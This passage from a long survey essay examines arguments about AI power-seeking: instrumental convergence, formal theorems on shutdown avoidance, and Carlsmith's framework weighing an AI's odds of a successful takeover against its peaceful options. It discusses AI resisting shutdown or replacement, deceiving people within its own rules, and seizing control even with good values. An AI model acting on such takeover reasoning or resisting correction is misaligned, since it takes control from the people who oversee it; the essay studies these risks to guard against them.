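Changing standard: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of the world at successive times, V₀ is the agent's present goal, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the goals it will have at those times. An agent with the fixed standard has a strong reason to keep its goal, while one with the changing standard would want to give itself goals that were very easy to achieve. Southan replied that the argument doesn't assume either formula. An agent might foresee that it will not achieve its present goal and regard that as irrelevant because it will no longer have that goal.

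The critic seems to be right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it tomorrow. The argument is more plausible for goals that can lapse without loss, as when someone who meant to have cake no longer wants it. An AI with such goals might be safer, since it would have less reason to stop people from correcting them. But one commenter pointed out that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs of this kind, and Southan accepted that an AI might keep its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality.

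### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also assumes that we know what it is for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin thinks this is harder to define than it looks. A natural suggestion is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but more likely than what? The answer can't be "than doing nothing". If an applicant will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal, though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin finds similar counterexamples to other fixed baselines, and concludes that we should always compare one action with another. On this view, doing φ rather than ψ promotes goal G if and only if

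Pr(G | φ) > Pr(G | ψ)

Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would plausibly promote almost any goal better than acquiring none. This isn't very alarming, because an AI will rarely face only those two options. Similarly, eating people would serve almost any goal a man called Brett might have better than eating poison would, but that is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to have nothing else to eat.

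If the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, the claim would be alarming if true, but Sharadin thinks it is false of many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument also fails on a rival account of promotion, which is based on how closely the world comes to match the goal.

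A defender of Bostrom could reply that a million dollars might help a little, for instance if the shop suddenly raised its prices, but anyone who set out to earn it first would not get any gum today. The reply works better for goals without a deadline. An AI that wanted to be sure of having gum for ever, or to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, could always find a use for more money, just as the AI with the jar of titanium cubes never stops defending it. Sharadin would say that this abandons Bostrom's original plan, because it depends on what sort of goal the AI has. That seems correct, but it offers limited comfort, since developers may well want AIs that pursue large, open-ended goals such as making scientific discoveries or increasing a company's profits.

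Sharadin also distinguishes having a reason from having a strong one. Even if nearly every agent had some reason to acquire extreme resources, the reason might be so weak that other considerations almost always outweighed it.

### Random plans that succeed

Some people think these debates pay too much attention to what an AI wants. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, argued that the danger lies in the plans themselves. He considered all the plans that anyone could write down and kept only those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat of technology, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. If one of these were chosen at random, with shorter plans more likely, Bensinger held that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even if nobody involved hated people. A plan powerful enough to achieve the feat will usually involve steps that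 are deadly to humans, and only a small proportion of successful plans avoid them.

Alexander Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, replies that Bensinger is making a different claim. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions, whereas Bensinger claims that most *successful plans* are dangerous, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Turner argues that both claims depend on the AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it chooses what to do. Claiming that "most" plans are dangerous requires saying how likely each plan is, and treating short plans as more likely already assumes something about how AIs choose.

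Turner compares the situation to a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The layout prevents anyone from having both, but visitors still choose which fruit they get. Similarly, the world determines how much an AI would lower its chance of success by considering only safe plans. If no safe plan could succeed, the task would be dangerous whatever the AI was like. If safe plans were easy to find, the danger would come entirely from the AI. Between these extremes, an AI that refused harmful plans would keep looking for a safe one and fail more often.

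Turner is right that we can't predict what an AI will do from the number of dangerous plans without assuming something about how it chooses among them. Most of the routes a tank could take across a city go through people's houses, but tank drivers on parade keep to the road. One commenter nevertheless defended explaining outcomes by counting possibilities, using an example from physics. If two equal containers of gas are connected, very few of the possible arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side. This explains well why someone who closes the door between the containers will not trap 55% on one side, even though a device that tracked every particle could in principle do it. The commenter claimed only that Turner had not shown that AI plans are unlike gas particles.

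Developers have some influence over which plans an AI prefers, unlike a person closing a door, who has no way of selecting particles. It is unclear how much of that influence remains when developers also train the AI hard to succeed. Turner allows that a weaker version of Bensinger's claim might be true, namely that strong optimisation for success tends by default to produce AIs that choose dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous.

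## Mathematical results on power-seeking

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal case for instrumental convergence with proofs. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner later disagreed with Bensinger about random plans.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a simple model of an agent in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward loses 10% of its value for every step the agent has to wait. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal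 policy collects the most reward on average, after discounting.

Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and let the reward function vary. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they measure how well an agent could do, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per step, so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

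Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. An agent that can choose among n states in this way has power n/(n + 1).

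Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. One state has more options than another if, after some relabelling of states, it allows everything the other allows and more. They also prove that an optimal agent tends to choose the action that leads to more options, provided it has no other way of reaching the states beyond either action.

"Tends to" here means "does so for most reward functions", where "most" has a technical meaning. In the video game Pac-Man, a player might have to choose between walking into a ghost and escaping to eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a reward function assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. These numbers can be arranged among the three endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a piece of fruit is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions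 favour an action if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action as favour the alternative. Equal numbers are enough, so "most" can be weaker than it sounds, although they also prove that the numbers are not always equal when one action leads to strictly more useful options.

In a simple case, the counting gives an exact probability. Suppose shutdown leads to a single end state, while staying on lets the agent choose among n others. The agent remains for ever in the end state it reaches, and cares only about the reward there. Each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + 1 end states is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best with probability n/(n + 1), which is 90% when n is 9.

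Few realistic environments have the exact symmetry that the theorem about actions requires. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another result, for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For any given state, most reward functions lead such an agent to settle elsewhere if it has other states to settle in. It may still pass through the given state on its way. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so for most reward functions it avoids shutdown altogether.

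These results are not true by definition. In one counterexample, an agent choosing between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3 has a two-in-three chance of preferring the less powerful state, because the more powerful one is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues also warn that their theorems assume optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds and do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. However, they conjecture that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

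### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option outside, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the simple case above, suppose 91 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state and the other nine states stay the same. The best of the 100 states is then in Dreamland with probability 91%, so the agent that was very likely to refuse shutdown is now very likely to enter Dreamland.

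If this conclusion is right, we could easily make AIs safe by teaching them about Dreamland. The alternative is to say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dreams are and value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to that answer. But then the number of states doesn't matter much, so we can't infer much from a model representing shutdown as one state rather than a hundred.

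A defender of the theorems could count only the differences between endings that goals are likely to be about. A paperclip maximiser gets no more paperclips from one dream than from another, so Dreamland counts as a single ending for it, and staying on is again the better choice nine times out of ten. That seems reasonable, but the result now depends on a judgement about what an AI is likely to care about, as well as on the layout of its environment. Staying on may well still be better for most goals, because an agent that stays on can affect a great many things and a dreaming one can affect only its own thoughts, but this doesn't support the specific figure of 90%.

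Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern the wrong behaviour. An AI that avoids shutdown need not be trying to disempower anyone. Shutdown avoidance helps to explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was already seeking control, but not why it would seek control. Turner and colleagues have only their conjecture about resources to explain that. By power they also mean only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, which an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek too.

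He is right about what the theorems prove, but shutdown avoidance is still serious. Most ways of coping with a flawed goal, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of correcting a proxy in stages, depend on people being able to stop an AI and change what it is doing. An AI that prevented this could do lasting harm without trying to rule the world.

### From random goals to trained ones

Thorstad's most important objection is that we can't learn much about an agent by counting rearrangements of its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, so half of the possible arrangements favour robbery. Add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, and three-quarters of the arrangements favour a crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values were not assigned at random. Turner and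 colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Two later papers come closer to real training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022, drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It covers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one group of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that leads to A has a rearrangement that leads to B. If each such setting has n of these rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then among the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

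The theorem applies to expected utility maximisers, to satisficers, and to quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution over plans, so limiting an AI's search in these ways doesn't remove the tendency. It doesn't apply to an agent that always does the same thing, but such an agent isn't much use. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Players trained with DQN, an early deep-learning method, never left the first room, whichever items earned a reward. A method that explored better could train a player to fetch a key or a sword, depending on which earned more reward.

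The example also suggests a partial answer to Dreamland. The reward depends on which items the player is carrying, not on every detail of the screen, so a thousand nearly identical screens don't affect the count. But the majority also shrinks. When the player can explore only three extra rooms, the proof relies on a single rearrangement, which swaps the values of a key and a sword. This guarantees only that at least as many reward functions lead the player to leave the first room as to stay in it.

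Retargetability doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about training, though. If developers can train an AI to have almost any goal, they can train it to have a good one, and the theorem treats a carefully chosen reward function just like a random rearrangement of it. Another gap is that reward changes an AI during training, but the AI need not end up wanting reward. In a blog post about the later paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision makers tend to seek power*, Turner criticises *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for overlooking this.

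Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close the gap. They consider all training-compatible goals, meaning every goal for which the AI's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

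Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in an entirely new situation, where it can either shut down or stay on. None of the states it can now reach came up in training, so swapping the rewards of two of them turns one goal compatible with training into another. Suppose a goal favours shutdown, and we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent could have collected the larger reward only once by shutting down, but it can now collect it many times by staying on. If the agent cares enough about the future and there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour staying on.

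This result is a mathematical proof, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that rewards are never negative, so the agent can't lose reward by staying on. It also assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training, and that the agent can't return to any state it knew in training, so nothing it learned there constrains what it wants now. Real training seems to be different. In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal carried over to new levels in an orderly way, not at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly observes that Krakovna and Kramar replace the idealisation that the agent is optimal with another, that it learns some goal compatible with its training.

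Thorstad's objection therefore stands. The theorems are a guide to what AIs would do if training left their goals in new situations more or less to chance. Only evidence about training can show how much training leaves to chance.

### Power as a choice of lotteries

All these theorems are about agents that collect rewards state by state, or about particular kinds of decision procedure. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) instead uses decision trees, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices, others depend on chance, and every path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries there.

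Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility and has a random utility function. He assumes that the distribution of utility functions treats all outcomes alike, that it gives every range of utility functions some probability, and that the agent is certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

Suppose the drinks machine in the hall serves tea, coffee or juice at random, each with probability 1/3. The machine in the kitchen does the same, but also has a button that always gives juice. The kitchen therefore offers every lottery that the hall does, and more. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. It can't do worse there, because it can still pick any lottery in the smaller set. And for any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything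 in the smaller set, as do all utility functions close enough to that one. An agent that likes juice best will go to the kitchen, while one that likes juice least has no use for the button and can choose either machine at random.

Now suppose the kitchen machine instead has a dial that lets the agent set the three probabilities however it likes, as long as none falls below 20%. Whatever its tastes, the agent can improve on equal chances by moving some probability from a drink it likes less to one it likes more. Proposition 2 is that if the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger one, without touching its edge, a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. As in the dial example, the proof has the agent take the best lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability towards an outcome it prefers, which gives a better lottery that is still in the larger set.

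An agent may therefore accept a loss or a risk to gain power in this sense. The propositions also support some items on Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which it could normally have had by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But most real choices open some possibilities and close off others, so Tarsney expects that one set of lotteries will rarely contain all of another.

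Relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, lets us compare sets that don't contain one another, but the result is weaker. Suppose going left yields outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going right offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels A and B, the right-hand branch includes the lottery on the left and adds another. Yet a random agent is equally likely to go either way, since it goes left if it prefers A to B and right if it prefers B to A.

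Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An easy-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1, while a hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. With ten outcomes, the easy-to-please agent has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second, so it prefers the first. The hard-to-please agent has 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so it prefers the second.

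| What the agent can do | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Bring about any outcome for certain | 1 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent would rather rule out the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent would rather make the one it wants more likely. Whichever option we rank first, the ranking will usually be wrong if most agents are the kind that prefers the other, so we have to know something about what the agents want to predict their choice.

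The bottom row of the table shows what Tarsney calls absolute power. No agent can do better than absolute power, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power, which they might get if they became far more capable than people. It may predict little where even the most powerful agents can't hope to dominate, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

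Some agents would not seek even absolute power. The easy-to-please agent in the table can already get everything it wants by ruling out one outcome, so it would run no risk to gain more control. An AI might also dislike the act of seeking power, though Tarsney points out that if we knew nothing about its preferences, we should think it just as likely to enjoy doing so. He does not argue that real AIs will have random goals, but he thinks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

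### Power over people

An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from anyone else. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the toppings, but only because the others defer. If they wanted different things and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower others.

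In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so gain power-to, but patients who recover gain it too. Instrumental convergence is mainly a claim about power-to. So it is a mistake to argue that people will lose power because AIs will seek it and one party's gain in power is always another's loss.

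According to Bales, people could lose power in at least three ways. One is *domination*, in which AIs have illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate the players if they consent and the coach acts for their good. Another is *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter. The third is *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. People might be disenfranchised without being incapacitated if AIs made all the important decisions but left everyone in comfort. Thorstad points out that the notion of power in Turner and colleagues' theorems matches none of the three.

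An AI's power-to could still lead to any of them. The AI might take scarce land or materials that people need, or change the world in ways that make it harder to live in. It might also seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales thinks these two motives are strongest in a middle range of ability. A weak AI couldn't control people, and an extremely capable one might gain little from their work and have little reason to fear their anger. But it might still harm them by changing the world.

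How much power an AI would seek also depends heavily on whether its final goals are open-ended, as with other instrumental goals. A system whose only goal is to give good advice about a share trade in the next minute would have little use for control of civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible might have reason to prevent even minor human interference. Bales considers it an open question whether AIs will have open-ended goals, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will take steps to prevent it.

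## When an AI would gain by taking control

Instrumental convergence gives an AI, at most, some reason to seek power. Whether the AI acts on that reason depends on what else it wants, how likely it is to succeed, and what it could expect if it left people in charge. Carlsmith now thinks that much of the literature, including his own 2021 report, moved too quickly from having a reason to acting on it. In 2024 he proposed a framework, revised in 2025, that compares an AI's best plan for taking control with its best peaceful plan.

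### What an AI needs before it would try

This comparison matters only for AIs that can plan and whose plans determine what they do. Such an AI must also stick to its plans, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Takeover must also be among the plans it considers.

An AI might not consider takeover because its values rule it out, or only because it hasn't noticed that it could gain. Most employees have never thought of embezzling money, and would reject the idea at once if they did. Carlsmith also imagines a sociopath who feels no guilt and could profit by robbing an elderly neighbour, but hasn't thought of it. If an AI resembled the sociopath, people would be safe only while a very intelligent system kept overlooking a way to get what it wanted.

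To gain by taking control, an AI must also want at least some result in the world, and it must care about results far enough ahead to have time to gain control and then use it.

Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because planning is useful. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the whole future. But a company might want an AI to help it grow over five years. An AI could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for instance if it learned that being harmless includes minimising harm in the distant future.

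### The five factors

If an AI meets these conditions, its decision depends on five factors. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million.

| Factor | For an AI | For the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good its best peaceful option is | How much she likes her job and salary |
| Ambition | How much it wants the control it would end up with | How much she wants $10 million if she has to live abroad under a false name |
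| Inhibition | How much it dislikes the steps it would have to take | How much she minds lying and stealing |
| Chance of success | How likely it thinks it is to gain control | About 50% |
| Aversion to failing | How bad a failed attempt would be | How much she fears getting caught |

An AI's ambition to take control depends on the kind of control it could get. A ruler who would like to govern a rich neighbouring country might not want it if conquering it required destroying its cities and killing its people. Similarly, an AI might have little use for a ruined world. If it needed help from AIs with other goals, it would also have to share whatever they won.

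Developers can therefore make takeover less attractive by making an attempt less likely to succeed, offering the AI a better peaceful option, or training it to have stronger scruples. Carlsmith compares this to preventing crime, which societies do partly by making theft difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. Developers could also make failure worse for the AI, but Carlsmith urges great caution about this, for ethical and practical reasons.

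### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how the factors might combine. It is only an illustration and not Carlsmith's formula, since he doesn't assume that AIs strictly maximise expected utility. Suppose an AI attempts takeover if

pT + (1 − p)F − C > B

Here p is its estimated chance of success, T is the value it puts on having control, F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of its best peaceful option. C is the cost set by its inhibitions. As long as success is better than failure, we can rearrange this as

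p > (B + C − F)/(T − F)

Let control be worth 1 and failure 0. If the AI has no inhibitions, it makes an attempt once p exceeds B.

| AI | B | F | C | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly satisfied | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | Over 99% |
| Dissatisfied | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Over 30% |
| Dissatisfied and afraid of failing | 0.3 | −1 | 0 | Over 65% |
| Dissatisfied, with strong inhibitions | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | Over 80% |
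| Dissatisfied, with stronger inhibitions | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | None is high enough |

In the last row, even certain success would be worth only 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to the AI, and it can already get that much peacefully.

An AI with little to lose is dangerous even if an attempt to take control would probably fail. Suppose an AI expects its developers to replace it tomorrow with a system that has different goals. The peaceful option might then be hardly better for it than a failed attempt. Let B be the value the AI places on the peaceful option, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1. If B were 0.05, the AI would make any attempt with more than a 5% chance of success.

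An AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover would rely on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that today's AIs confidently attempt problems too ambitious for them to complete reliably. An overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that was bound to fail and still do a lot of damage.

The formula is also incomplete, because it counts the AI's inhibitions in full whether the AI succeeds or fails, and it scores each option separately. Carlsmith notes that a person might avoid an option because choosing it over the alternative would be greedy, a judgment that requires comparing the two.

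### How values and capability combine

Value difference makes an attempt more likely mainly by lowering B, the value the AI places on its best peaceful option. If value is fragile, for example, an AI may see little worth in the future that people would create. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the 2024 version of Carlsmith's essay, guessed that B would be very close to zero for such AIs. The commenter expected almost no overlap in values and doubted that people could successfully commit to sharing power.

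Greater capability raises p, the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. A dissatisfied AI with B at 0.3 would make an attempt if it had a 40% chance of success, while an AI with B at 0.95 would do so if it had a 97% chance. So the more capable an AI is, the smaller the value difference needed to make takeover worthwhile. Some capability and some value difference are still both necessary. An AI has no reason to try if it has no chance of success and failure would leave it worse off, or if it expects to get everything it wants from people, even if it is sure to succeed.

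Values also affect C, which would be high for an AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible but won't harm people to get them.

### When takeover is easy

The classic argument, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, assumes that a superintelligence could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Carlsmith separates these two assumptions. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be, because the expected loss from failure, (1 − p)F, is close to zero. If there are many routes to control, the AI can look for one that its inhibitions allow. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might find a plan that deceives everyone without meeting its own definition of a lie.

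An AI that could take over easily could usually do so in many ways, but not always. It might have only one plan, which is almost sure to work but requires killing thousands of people. A strong aversion to killing could still stop the AI from carrying it out.

If p is close to 1 and C is close to 0, the AI needs only T > B, so a gain of 1% is enough. This is why, in Bostrom's example, an AI with the task of making one paperclip takes over the world to make extra sure that it has succeeded. If the AI is already 99.99% sure that the paperclip exists, and a failed takeover would destroy it, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 99.99%. The example therefore makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing to take over the world and runs almost no risk of failing.

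Tarsney allows two exceptions to the appeal of near-absolute power. An agent may already expect something very good without it (a high B in the formula), or seeking it may have very serious downsides (a high C).

Carlsmith suspects that an AI might find it harder to get around its inhibitions than the classic argument assumes. If developers had good control over those inhibitions, they could make the AI averse to lying, manipulation, hacking, anything that people would object to at the time, and takeover itself. The AI would then struggle to find a plan for taking control that avoided all of these. But developers may find it as difficult to give an AI the inhibitions they intend as to give it the right goals.

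### Takeover by an AI with good values

An AI can satisfy T > B even if its values are good. Suppose it wants exactly the future that people want, but expects them to lose 5% of its value through avoidable mistakes, so it puts B at 0.95 and T at 1. If it has no objection to taking control and is more than 95% sure of success, taking over is better by its own standards and by theirs. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument seems to apply even to quite virtuous superintelligences.

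Yudkowsky describes a benevolent ruler of this kind, which he calls a "Sovereign", in a list of reasons for pessimism on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. It would share people's "extrapolated" wishes and optimise whole galaxies without letting anyone stop it.

Yudkowsky uses an example in his earlier work to explain what he means by extrapolation. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, though he asked for box A. An AI that acted on wishes of this kind might often overrule people's requests because it knew more than they did.

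A successful Sovereign would take control even though its values matched people's. People would lose control of the future but still get the future they wanted. If they had knowingly built the AI to rule, they would have consented to this. But an AI with the same values, built as an assistant, might take control without asking anyone.

Yudkowsky thinks human values are far too complicated for anyone to build a Sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what people want, on the first try. The alternative he discusses is a corrigible AI, which lets people stop and correct it even though it doesn't want exactly what they want. He considers this unworkable too, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown. He compares making an AI corrigible to training a system until it understands arithmetic, then trying to make it believe, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. MIRI's own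 researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't try to bring it about, and they did not find one.

His comparison with arithmetic assumes that an AI cares only about results. But an AI might also care who makes the decisions. If it thought that people had a right to govern themselves, it would count taking control as a loss, even if it expected to rule well.

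This matters most when an AI's values are nearly right. Such an AI might take over for a small improvement, and people could then no longer correct what was still wrong with its goals. If value is fragile, they might lose almost everything.

### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

One hopeful possibility is that AIs will have strange goals that take very few resources to satisfy, which would make B high. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

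The post proposes a way to find the right payment for an AI that wants, say, high scores. Developers offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They adjust the payment until the AI has no preference between the two, and then keep paying unless they catch it undermining their control. If all the AI's unintended goals are cheap to satisfy, it should not attempt takeover unless its chance of success exceeds

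0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep their promise

An AI that fully trusted the people promising it payments would need a 99% chance of success to gain by taking control, but one that gave them even odds of keeping their word would need only 49.5%. It could also be hard to find out what an AI wants. In the post's test of a version of the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. And if an AI also had a few ambitious goals, satisfying the easier ones might leave it free to concentrate on the others, though it would still risk losing its payments.

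In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many goals will probably have at least one that it can't fully satisfy. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for air but won't go on to stockpile oxygen. The diver may still always want more money or a better world, so their desires as a whole can't be satisfied. Even an AI with a single modest goal, such as having a jar of titanium cubes, might keep building defences around the jar because it never considers it secure enough.

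Such an AI may always want more, but that leaves open how much more. If the insatiable goals account for only 1% of what the AI cares about, people might be able to keep B at 0.99. The AI would then still be unwilling to risk everything on a takeover with a 90% chance of success, and would go ahead only if success were nearly certain. According to the post on satiation itself, however, its proposal doesn't scale to AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

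Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that could be satisfied might still be deadly. If it wanted only a few solar systems, it would start with the nearest resources, which are on Earth. It might also get rid of people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

Developers may also prefer AIs that are harder to satisfy. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another AI. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, doubts that it would be easy to build an extremely intelligent AI that wouldn't make the effort to reshape the world.

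However, an AI that is easy to satisfy may still work hard, just as an employee who wants only a modest salary may work hard to keep it. According to the post on satiation, an AI that received most of what it wanted in advance might make less effort, but it might also stop cheating to raise its scores and do better work on tasks that people find hard to check.

### Risk aversion

An AI might also prefer a safe, modest gain to a gamble on controlling everything. Suppose it values a share x of the world's resources at √x, and can get a quarter of them peacefully. The quarter is worth 0.5 and everything is worth 1, so the AI would attempt a takeover only if it had more than a 50% chance of success. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would need only a chance above 25%.

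*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests whether developers can train AIs to be risk-averse, which could make it easier for people to reach cooperative arrangements with them. The researchers trained with twelve versions of a document describing a risk-averse character, along with three controls. The training had the unwanted side effect of increasing the preference for short-sighted rewards, and the researchers caution against using it as a layer of safety until people understand such effects better.

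Risk aversion offers little protection once success is nearly certain. An AI that needs a 50% chance of success before it tries to take control will go ahead if the chance is 99%. Risk aversion could even make takeover more attractive. If an AI thought that people might switch it off at any moment, and that an attempt to take control was almost sure to work, it would see leaving people in charge as the riskier option.

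### Not wanting control

High satisfaction and risk aversion protect people mainly because an AI's attempt to take control might fail. An AI that didn't want control at all would be safer. If it found world domination as unappealing as Thorstad thinks most people do, T might be lower than B, in which case even certain success (p = 1) would give it no reason to try.

An aversion to ruling is harder to get round than an aversion to lying or killing, because an AI might be able to take control without lying or killing but not without ending up in control. The aversion still has to outweigh what the AI would gain. An aversion of 0.05 wouldn't deter an AI that expected to gain 0.1 from taking over. The aversion must also be fairly precise. As Carlsmith notes, an AI that runs a company can't refuse every kind of power, only the kinds that people don't intend it to have. It might misjudge which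 kinds those are, or refuse to rule but be willing to design another AI that would.

A short time horizon can also protect people even when a takeover would be certain to succeed. If an AI cares only about the next month, and gaining control would take a year, it has nothing to gain from control. But a more capable AI might take over in a day, which would leave it most of the month to use its power. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives two further reasons for caution. An AI's short-term preferences may become longer-term while it is in use, and someone who wanted to overthrow its developers might win its help by offering it what it wanted straight away.

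## Conflict, trade and law between agents with different goals

An AI deciding whether to take control compares its prospects if it tries with its best peaceful option, which may be a deal with people. Rivals can usually gain from a deal, because a fight is risky and destroys some of what they are fighting over. If they agree to divide things roughly as they would expect a fight to divide them, they can also share what the fight would have destroyed.

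### The case for a deal

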